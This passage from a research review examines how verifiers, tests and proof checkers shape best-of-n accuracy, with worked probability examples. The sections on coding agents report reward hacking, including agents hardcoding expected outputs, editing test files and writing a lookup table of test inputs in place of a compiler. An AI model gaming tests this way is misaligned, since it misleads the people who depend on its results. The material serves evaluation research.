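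Larger benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reviewed GitHub issues, runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a repair can therefore pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to measure how often wrong repairs pass the tests. They had language models write plausible but wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. These agents had not used the benchmark's own tests to choose their repairs. An agent that did would probably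 submit a larger share of wrong repairs.

The 20% may be too high. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. Twenty-five of the repairs failed a new test because they did not convert passwords to text, which matters only if a password isn't already text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords. They took steps to remove tests that were too specific to the original fix, but reasonable engineers could still disagree about whether all 25 repairs are wrong.

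Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many in this benchmark are. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. Such flaws lower scores, while tests that are too lenient raise them, so a published score on SWE-bench Verified contains errors in both directions.

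Strict tests can still inflate a selected score. If only a program with a certain function name can pass, a model that draws many samples may eventually guess the name, and this will count as a gain in programming ability. A model may also remember the name. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

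OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which produces false positives. This was the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to a review by AI agents under human supervision, and in 9.4% according to experienced engineers. The two reviews differed more on this flaw than on any other.

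### Agents that write code for the tests

The ceiling calculation assumes that F is fixed. But an agent that can read the tests while it works can raise F by writing programs that pass without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. If every wrong program passed, the ceiling would equal π and selection would add nothing.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents' programs fall short of what the visible tests suggest. Its 30 large programming tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification required everything the hidden tests checked.

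Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 points. The largest gaps were on large tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps, as Stroebl and colleagues also found for much shorter programs. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs.

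More search did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of spending extra steps, one of which always kept the version with the best visible score. With OpenAI's agent Codex, that method produced the largest gap of the three, but with the open-source agent OpenCode, it did better than a search over many branches. The worst gaps persisted throughout the runs and often grew.

Zhao and colleagues label the whole difference reward hacking, which is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of cheating. A program written in good faith can have bugs in the parts that the visible tests don't reach. Whether an agent cheated matters for judging its conduct, but a false positive lowers the ceiling either way.

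*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could write the expected outputs into the program or edit the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code openly cheated on some problems. A language-model judge caught the clear cases well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. It may therefore help to read the program as well as run it, at least when the cheating is obvious.

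### Expert review of accepted proofs

Mathematical research provides a test with much harder questions and no answer key. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues in an online database. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. The agent writes a solution in ordinary language, checks it with a separate verifier running on the same kind of model, and revises it until the verifier accepts it or the attempts run out.

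The verifier approved solutions to 212 problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what human mathematicians made of them. They could give a definite verdict on 200:

- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 (25%) were technically correct but answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one.
- 13 (6.5%) were correct and answered the problem as intended.

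Nine of the last 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature. The other four seemed to be new, though two of them were only partial.

The same approach had done far better on easier problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report Aletheia's results on olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026).

| Problems | Share for which the agent returned a solution | Accuracy of the returned solutions |
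|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-level problems | 97% | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| 700 open Erdős problems | 30% | 31.5% (6.5% as intended) |

The comparison is rough, because the agent ran on somewhat different versions of the model and revises its solutions instead of just resampling them. Still, the verifier's approval meant much less on the harder problems, as Bayes' rule predicts. The agent had an approved and technically correct solution to only 63 of the 700 Erdős problems, and it returned a flawed solution to 137 of the rest, or a little over a fifth. On problems that the agent usually solves, that error rate would produce few flawed solutions relative to correct ones. Here, the flawed solutions outnumbered the correct ones by more than two to one.

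The verifier was still useful. It cut 700 problems to 212, and Feng and colleagues say they could not have examined solutions to all 700 by hand. The experts were also fallible. Five mathematicians read the original solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the successes. One of them considered it wrong because a key step was not rigorous enough, and the five still disagreed after discussing it.

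### Domains with proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean are the natural exception to this view, and Stroebl and colleagues make the same exception. If F is zero, the ceiling is 100% for every question that the model has any chance of answering, and only cost limits further sampling. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the use of this approach on Erdős problems. GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them in January 2026, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean.

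Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, have since made a benchmark of this kind from 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and false positives from a lenient judge can't have inflated that score. Lean does make the task harder in one respect, because it contains only a tiny part of the mathematical literature. A model can't simply cite most known results and may have to prove them first.

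However, the formal statement may not be what anyone meant to ask. For example, Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75, which wasn't trivial, as the database stated it. The database had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, but Lean would have accepted a proof of the flawed version.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle also solved problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection exam for China's olympiad team.

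Formal statements remove one common source of error. Most of Aletheia's misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted definition, and a formal statement has to settle on one. An expert can also check a statement once, instead of checking every proposed proof. But mistakes in a statement often make it easier to prove, so a search through many problems tends to pick out the faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of the statements in a collection are faulty and easy to prove, and that a model can prove 1% of the others. By Bayes' rule, only about 16% of the proofs that Lean accepts would answer the intended question, which is close to the figure for the hardest programs.

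## The view that the gain is the verifier's own skill

A verifier that is a capable model may be able to answer the question without seeing any candidates. It can then raise the score by working out its own answer and returning the candidate that matches. This gain reflects how well the verifier solves questions, and is only weak evidence of how good the policy is or whether the verifier can tell good candidates from bad ones.

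Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy is a random guesser like the one described earlier, whose eight guesses include the correct option on 76.7% of questions. Suppose the verifier would answer 90% of the questions correctly by itself, and returns its own answer whenever that answer is among the guesses. The selected answer is then right at least 69% of the time, up from 16.7% for a single guess. Because the policy guesses at random, the whole gain comes from the verifier, even though every returned answer came from the policy and selected accuracy stays below coverage.

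People who take this view therefore want to know how well the verifier scores when it answers the questions itself. If it does just as well without seeing the candidates, a user could skip the sampling and have the verifier answer directly.

### Verifiers with and without candidates

*Selecting or Solving?* makes this comparison. Qwen3.5-27B looked at up to 64 frames from each video and answered each question eight times. A second model, the verifier, then looked at its own set of frames, read the question and the eight candidate answers, and picked one. The same verifier also answered each question with the candidates withheld. The study calls the difference the Selection Increment:

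Selection Increment = accuracy when selecting − accuracy when answering alone.

A positive increment means the candidates helped the verifier. The study reports it alongside the margin over a majority vote, which takes almost no extra compute once the candidates exist.

The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks: Video-Holmes, TempCompass, MLVU-Test, VRBench and EgoSchema. The video questions discussed earlier, on which the vote scored 58.9%, came from Video-Holmes, the hardest of the five for Qwen3.5-27B. Four other models acted as verifiers for the same eight answers to each question.

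| Verifier | Alone | Selecting | Selection Increment | Margin over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |

Phi-3.5-V, the weakest verifier, gained the most from the candidates but was still less accurate than a vote among them. The four verifiers' accuracy varies by 22 points when they answer alone but by only 10 when they select, so the increment shrinks almost automatically as verifiers get better at answering alone. If Phi-3.5-V had copied the most common candidate every time, its increment would have been 26 points.

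The result for GPT-5.6 Sol counts against a simple version of this view. When it answered alone, it was right less often than a single answer from Qwen3.5-27B (55.6%), so its own skill cannot account for all of the 62.0% the two models reached together. It saw half as many frames as Qwen3.5-27B, which may have lowered its score when it answered alone. The two models probably made different enough mistakes that combining them beat either one.

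### Answers from outside the pool

That 3.1-point margin depends partly on the scoring rule. The usual scoring credits a correct pick even if none of the eight candidates chose that option. Strict scoring credits a correct pick only if at least one candidate chose it, which reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's margin on Video-Holmes to 1.8 points. That is too small to be convincing given how many comparisons the study made, and the study doesn't claim it.

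The verifier's solving is clearer on TempCompass. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, scored 87.2% when selecting among Qwen3.5-27B's answers, 7.9 points above the vote. But it scored 88.3% alone, so using Muse in place of Qwen3.5-27B would have worked slightly better. When selecting, Muse gave an answer that wasn't in the pool on 4.7% of the questions, and it was right on more than four-fifths of those. Strict scoring doesn't count these correct answers, which lowers Muse's accuracy to 83.3%, still about 4 points above the vote. Even those 4 points may come from solving, because strict scoring cannot detect when a verifier works out an answer and then finds it in the pool.

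The study also had Muse write the candidates for about 1,000 TempCompass questions. The vote then scored 87.5%, and selection with Muse as the verifier scored 0.4 points lower. The gain disappeared once the policy was as good as the verifier, as this view predicts. *Selecting or Solving?* offers a different explanation, that a vote this accurate leaves little to improve, and the experiment can't separate the two.

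On some benchmarks, the study ran both Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol on Qwen3.5-27B's answers, and the results show why neither the margin nor the increment is enough by itself.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Vote | Margin over the vote | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | Muse | 79.2% | +7.9 | −1.1 |
| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | +9.4 | +1.2 |
| MLVU-Test | Muse | 73.2% | +0.8 (not significant) | +5.7 |
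| MLVU-Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9% | −2.0 (not significant) | +11.2 |
| VRBench | Muse | 91.0% | −3.3 | +3.7 |
| VRBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | −1.6 | +4.0 |

Selection is worthwhile only if it beats both the vote and the verifier answering alone. Someone who saw only the margins would use Muse to select on TempCompass, where it does better alone, while the increments by themselves would lead them to use a verifier on VRBench, where both verifiers lose to a vote that needs no verifier. In the table, only GPT-5.6 Sol on TempCompass clearly beats both, and strict scoring cuts its accuracy as a selector from 88.5% to 84.3%, below the 87.4% it scores alone.

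A large gap between the vote and coverage didn't predict success either. The gap was about 14 points on MLVU-Test, where neither verifier beat the vote, and about 11 on TempCompass, where both did.

The study's design favours the view because the candidates were option letters without any reasoning, so the verifier had little to examine except the video. A program or an agent's log gives a verifier more to examine. In the database example from Kwok and colleagues, the verifier could spot a badly designed check without being able to write the faster query.

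### A stronger helper in mathematics

The same attribution problem comes up in text. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) used 150 competition mathematics questions. A small model, R1-8B, scored 69.6% by voting over 16 answers. A stronger model, Qwen3-30B, then answered each question eight times. If at least five of those eight agreed on an answer that differed from the small model's vote, that answer replaced the vote.

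Accuracy rose by 14 points, to about 84%. But a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone also scored 84%, without using the small model's 16 answers. The stronger model never saw the small model's answers, so all of the improvement came from solving the problems itself. Ma and Zhang tried all six pairings of three models, and none clearly beat the better model alone.

### What verifiers respond to besides correctness

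A verifier that isn't solving the question may also not be judging whether the candidates are correct. On EgoSchema, Phi-3.5-V chose option A more often than it was correct, by 8 percentage points. It chose option E on 13.4% of questions, although E was correct on 23.4%. The stronger verifiers chose A about as often as it was correct. Because the options were always lettered in order, the results in *Selecting or Solving?* cannot distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A.

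The format of the reply mattered too. The prompt asked for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, but Phi-3.5-V sometimes returned only the letter. In those bare replies it chose A too often, by 7 to 32 points depending on the benchmark and the number of frames. Its replies in the requested format showed no significant excess of A. The questions don't explain this difference, because InternVL3-38B had no such preference on the MLVU-Test questions that Phi-3.5-V answered with only a letter.

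Order also affects choices between longer candidates. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) had a model choose among eight database queries, then shuffled them and had it choose again. The model picked the same query 19.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random choice. Some of the queries may have been equally good, so a changed choice isn't always a mistake, but 19.0% is still very low. Combining choices over several orderings of small groups raised the rate of repeated picks to 29.0%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' picks shift towards the start of the list as the list gets longer, even when the correct answers are evenly spread.

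Scoring candidates against a written rubric doesn't remove the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed rubric order with a balanced set of orders. Even for the least biased judge, switching between the two changed the top-ranked response in 21–38% of cases.

A test can also overrate a verifier if the test's wrong answers are too easy to reject. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, paired true statements about videos with two kinds of false statement. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. The first false statement was a denial that the phone ever appears, and the second was a claim that the jars were fully visible at that moment. A verifier can reject the first by detecting the phone, but has to check the jars to reject the second. InternVL3.5-38B preferred the true statement to a denial 86.5% of the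 time. It still did so 74.6% of the time with the video removed, so most of its success didn't depend on the video.

This affected which verifier looked best. Weng and Huang compared four models, each judging either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Choosing the verifier by its score on denials always selected InternVL3.5-38B judging directly. When the false statement changed a detail, that verifier was right only 54.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Choosing by the score on changed details raised this accuracy to 63.0%.

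Changed details are also much closer to the mistakes that models make. Weng and Huang read 100 wrong answers from a separate model and found that 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. They had each verifier pick one of five answers from that model for each video. InternVL3.5-38B raised accuracy from 44% to about 48%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best direct judge on changed details, raised it to about 53%.

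### Questions where correct answers are a minority

An overall score combines questions on which the verifier's task differs greatly. If most samples are correct, a majority vote already finds the right answer, so the verifier can only match it or do worse. If only a minority are correct, the verifier has to reject most of the policy's samples to select a correct one.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports the two cases separately. The policy was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Korman had trained further on each task. It generated 32 candidates for each question in GSM8K and in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The verifier was a copy of the policy trained to reconstruct the policy's reasoning from the question and the answer. It scored each candidate by how probable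 the candidate's reasoning was, given its answer. The results cover only questions with both correct and incorrect candidates, because every selection method scores the same on the others.

| Questions | Number | Verifier | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K, correct answers a minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, correct answers a majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |
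| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| Countdown, correct answers a minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, correct answers a majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% |

On GSM8K overall, the difference between the verifier's score and the vote's was within chance. The verifier got about 27 more questions right where correct answers were a minority, but about 23 fewer where they were a majority, so the two effects mostly cancelled. On Countdown, nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from questions where correct answers were a minority. A Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which gives a verifier much more to check than a single number does.

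The minority questions matter most for attribution, because a verifier that just picks the most common candidate can have a respectable overall score but will do badly on them. Korman's verifier clearly did more than that. But it was trained on samples marked right or wrong, so some of its skill came from an answer key that the policy had no access to when answering.

Ma and Zhang separate the same two effects by counting how many wrong votes a method corrects and how many right votes it spoils. In one experiment, the model that produced the votes also wrote eight programs per question, and if enough of the programs agreed, their output replaced the vote. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.8 votes per hundred and spoiled 0.7, for a net gain of 2.1 points. Requiring six corrected 2.6 and spoiled none, for a similar net gain of 2.6 points.

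### When a model judges its own answers

The natural objection to this view is that some models improve by judging their own answers, as DeepSeek V4 Flash reportedly did on Terminal-Bench. No other model's knowledge is involved, so whatever produced the gain was already in the policy's weights. But judging is another run of the model, and the model may use that run to solve the question again.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this view with Qwen3-4B on 60 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, the model read four sampled solutions and wrote a final answer, which did not have to match any of them. In a separate run, it answered each problem without seeing the solutions.

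| Correct solutions among the four | After reading them | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, the model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time after reading them. A fresh attempt did better, so this need not reflect skilful use of flawed work. The fresh attempts were almost five times as long, however, and part of their advantage may come from the extra computation. When at least two solutions were correct, reading them helped a lot, but a vote did at least as well without extra computation. Reading the solutions scored highest only when exactly one was correct, and its advantage over a fresh attempt in that case was not statistically established. The results might differ for larger models.

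Other studies find that models gain little from judging themselves. In *Selecting or Solving?*, Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.95% when it verified its own Video-Holmes answers, against 58.90% for the vote. On TempCompass, it chose the most common candidate 95.1% of the time. The paper reports a Selection Increment of 28.7 points for the model on Video-Holmes, but this is too high because a limit on output length cut off many of the model's answers when it worked alone.

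*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 models. If they are right, pass@1 already includes much of the benefit of self-checking.

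Better solvers tend to be more accurate verifiers, but these results also suggest that a verifier no better at the task than the policy can help because it makes different mistakes. That would explain how GPT-5.6 Sol improved on Qwen3.5-27B's vote on Video-Holmes despite scoring lower alone.

More judging by the same model does not remove the mistakes it makes consistently. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, took pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Let p be the probability that the judge scores the incorrect answer at least as high as the correct one. This error rate splits into two parts:

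p = p² + p(1 − p).

Here p² is the squared bias, and p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much the ordering changes between repeated judgments. Averaging many judgments removes the variance by pushing p towards 0 or 1, but where p approaches 1, the judge prefers the wrong answer every time. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough judging, bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining error. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller model, using other models as judges reduced the bias.

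When a model judges its own answers, therefore, a gain cannot come from another model's knowledge. Self-judging does not show whether the model recognised a good answer or solved the question again, or why it keeps ranking some of its wrong answers above its correct ones.

### Controls that would settle the attribution

A paper that reports a gain from selection could settle most of this with a few extra measurements:

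- The verifier's accuracy without the candidates, given the same evidence and the same output limit. If it does as well alone, selection has added nothing to its own solving.
- A vote over several of the verifier's own answers, when the verifier is a stronger model. Ma and Zhang's 14-point gain looks much less impressive next to this figure.
- Strict scoring, with the share of picks that came from outside the pool.
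- Fresh attempts by the policy that use as much computation as the judging did, when a model judges itself.
- Repeated selection with the candidates in a different order and with different labels.
- Separate results for questions where correct answers are a minority, with counts of corrected and spoiled votes.
- The verifier's error rates on wrong answers that the policy itself wrote.

If selected accuracy under strict scoring is clearly above both the vote and the verifier alone, the policy and the verifier both contributed. Even then, the candidates may have helped only by narrowing the options, since choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among six. A paper could test this by replacing the policy's answers with random guesses, keeping the same number of distinct options and including the correct one equally often. Any gain that remained would not depend on which wrong answers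 the policy gave or how many times it repeated the right one.

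## What happens to accuracy as the number of samples grows

The three views imply different results for very large numbers of samples. If selection brings out ability that the model already has, more samples should keep helping, because coverage keeps rising. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, accuracy should level off. Accuracy could even fall, since a search through thousands of answers may turn up the few wrong ones that the verifier rates most highly. Researchers have observed all three outcomes. The outcome on any given question depends on how often the verifier's highest-scoring answers are right, which is hard to tell from the usual measures of verifier accuracy.

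### How the ROC curve determines accuracy

Lowering a verifier's acceptance threshold makes the verifier accept larger shares of both the right answers (T) and the wrong ones (F). The ROC curve plots T against F. It usually starts at (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, and always ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for a verifier that scores at random and 1 for a perfect one.

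Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-n accuracy on a single question depends only on this curve and on π, the chance that one sampled answer is right. The case of two answers is the simplest. Both are right with probability π². With probability 2π(1 − π) exactly one is right, and selection then succeeds if the verifier gives it the higher score. Hence

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π)·AUROC.

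For larger n, it is easier to work out the chance that a wrong answer wins. Take a wrong answer, and suppose that a share F of all wrong answers would score higher than it. A share T(F) of right answers would also score higher, so another random answer scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

The wrong answer wins if all n − 1 others score lower. F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each of the n answers has a chance of 1 − π of being wrong. Therefore

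accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1 − π)·n·∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

For a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1, so the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ, which is the coverage on that question.

When n is large, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except where F is tiny, so only the start of the curve matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

πT′(0) / (πT′(0) + 1 − π).

This is the Bayes' rule ceiling on accepted answers, with T′(0) in place of the ratio T/F. A slope T′(0) of 20 means a right answer is 20 times as likely as a wrong one to score near the very top. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100%.

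### Why small tests cannot predict large ones

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Verifier X gives a low score to half of the wrong answers and the same high score to all other answers. Verifier Y gives a high score to 53% of the right answers and 2.6% of the wrong ones, and the same low score to the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, so choosing the better-scored of two answers gives an accuracy of 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.75, or 28%, with either verifier. As the number of answers grows, accuracy approaches 33% with X and 83% with Y, because the slope of the ROC curve at the origin is 2 for X and 20 for Y.

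| Answers drawn | Coverage | Best-of-n with X | Best-of-n with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 41% |
| 8 | 83% | 33% | 59% |
| 16 | 97% | 33% | 75% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 33% | 83% |

X is good at identifying bad answers, but that helps little when there are many candidates. Y misses nearly half of the right answers, which matters less as the number of candidates grows because only one right answer needs a high score.

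Dorner and colleagues proved that, in general, measuring accuracy up to a certain number of samples can't show what happens to it beyond that number. Suppose that accuracy with some verifier levels off below 100%. Another verifier could match the measurements almost exactly and then approach 100% accuracy, and a third could match them and then drop to zero. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy can't drop, but the measurements still can't rule out an eventual rise to 100%.

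Small samples almost never contain the answers that decide the outcome of large ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two verifiers differ only in how often the top 0.01% of their scores belong to right answers, their best-of-10 accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, but their best-of-100,000 accuracies can differ by almost 100.

### Rejection sampling at the same cost

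The same example shows why rejection sampling can do better than best-of-n for the same number of samples. If a user of verifier Y keeps drawing until an answer gets a high score, this takes 7.9 draws on average, and the returned answer is right 83% of the time. Best-of-8 uses about as many draws but is right only 59% of the time. In 34% of cases, none of the eight answers gets a high score, so best-of-8 returns a low-scoring one. In many other cases, several answers get high scores, so some draws were unnecessary. Rejection sampling stops at the first high score and uses the saved draws on cases where none has appeared yet.

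Dorner and colleagues proved that, on any question where the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Any advantage disappears as the number of draws grows, because both methods approach the same accuracy. Rejection sampling is less convenient, because users control the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold, and can't easily draw the answers in parallel.

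### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. A verifier reasoned about each answer before rating its correctness from 0 to 10, and most tests used the average of five ratings. The researchers sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a handful of GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curve, and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions were very close to the accuracies from simulated best-of-n and rejection sampling, but the simulations reused the answers that had produced the ROC estimates. The test therefore confirms the formulas but doesn't show that anyone could predict accuracy on new questions.

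On one of these questions, different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. The same thing happened on the whole GSM8K test set. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers with few samples, but a clear gap opened as the number of samples grew. A test with only a few samples would have given no reason to prefer either verifier.

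Rejection sampling also beat best-of-n at small budgets on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the gap closed at larger budgets. The comparisons slightly disadvantaged rejection sampling, because it stopped after 25 draws and was marked wrong if the verifier had accepted none of them. The proofs apply to single questions, so the results on whole test sets are evidence that the pattern also holds on average across many questions.

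Accuracy is more likely to level off when the verifier rates answers on a short scale. If it gives many answers 10 out of 10, best-of-n picks among them at random, and more samples only add more ties. This may be one reason accuracy improved so little between 100 and 10,000 samples when Brown and colleagues selected answers with a reward model, though a reward model can also give answers distinct scores and still be wrong about which are best.

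### When accuracy falls

The slope of a question's ROC curve at a given score is the ratio of how common that score is among right answers to how common it is among wrong ones. If the curve is concave, an answer with a higher score is never less likely to be right. Drawing more answers can only raise the top score, so accuracy on that question can't fall. For accuracy to fall, answers with extremely high scores must be right less often than answers with merely high scores.

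*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes how this can happen by treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Average scores matter most when n is small, but when n is large the outcome depends on which group produces the more extreme high scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows.

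Suppose again that a model is right 20% of the time, and that scores follow normal distributions. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 1.5. Numerical integration gives roughly these accuracies:

| Answers drawn | Wrong answers' standard deviation is 1 | Wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
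| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 27% |
| 8 | 47% | 31% |
| 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 6% |

The verifiers look almost equally good when choosing between two answers, but when choosing among a thousand, one of them is right far less often than a random pick would be. Even with the good verifier, accuracy rises slowly compared with an oracle, which would be almost certain to return a right answer after 100 draws.

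Yano and colleagues estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of right and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. In the example this is e², or about 7, which is close to the actual peak. It is extremely sensitive to the spread of the scores. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the estimate would be about 270,000, and no ordinary test would reveal the danger.

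In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used a trained verifier to choose among sampled answers. Accuracy rose with the number of answers per problem up to about 400, then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier happened to rate highly.

A more recent experiment shows larger declines. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected with a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. Each answer counted as either right or wrong, so the ROC curve can't have been concave on every question.

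In one example, a word problem stated that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest contained lengthy reasoning but used half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400. Its final answer also wasn't in the required format. Incorrect formatting probably explains part of the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard too, because many of its tasks offer only a few options and random guessing would score well above 1.7%.

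Such declines may be uncommon with better reward models. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 samples instead of 64 and was 6 points below that peak at 256. The clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues masked the question's text but kept its place in the input, so missing information was not enough to cause the decline.

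In published collections of 32 answers per question from four models on five tasks, accuracy rarely declined as the number of samples grew, and every decline occurred in programming. With only 32 answers per question, these collections can't show what would happen at 512 or 10,000.

### Graded quality

Many answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, such as summaries or advice. For these, the counterpart of the ROC curve is the average quality of answers at each score percentile. Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

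V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

When n is large, the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ puts nearly all the weight on the highest percentiles. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Gui and colleagues proved that V can't have more peaks and troughs than Q. If quality never falls as the score rises, more samples never lower V. When answers are simply right or wrong, quality never falling as the score rises is equivalent to the score having a concave ROC curve.

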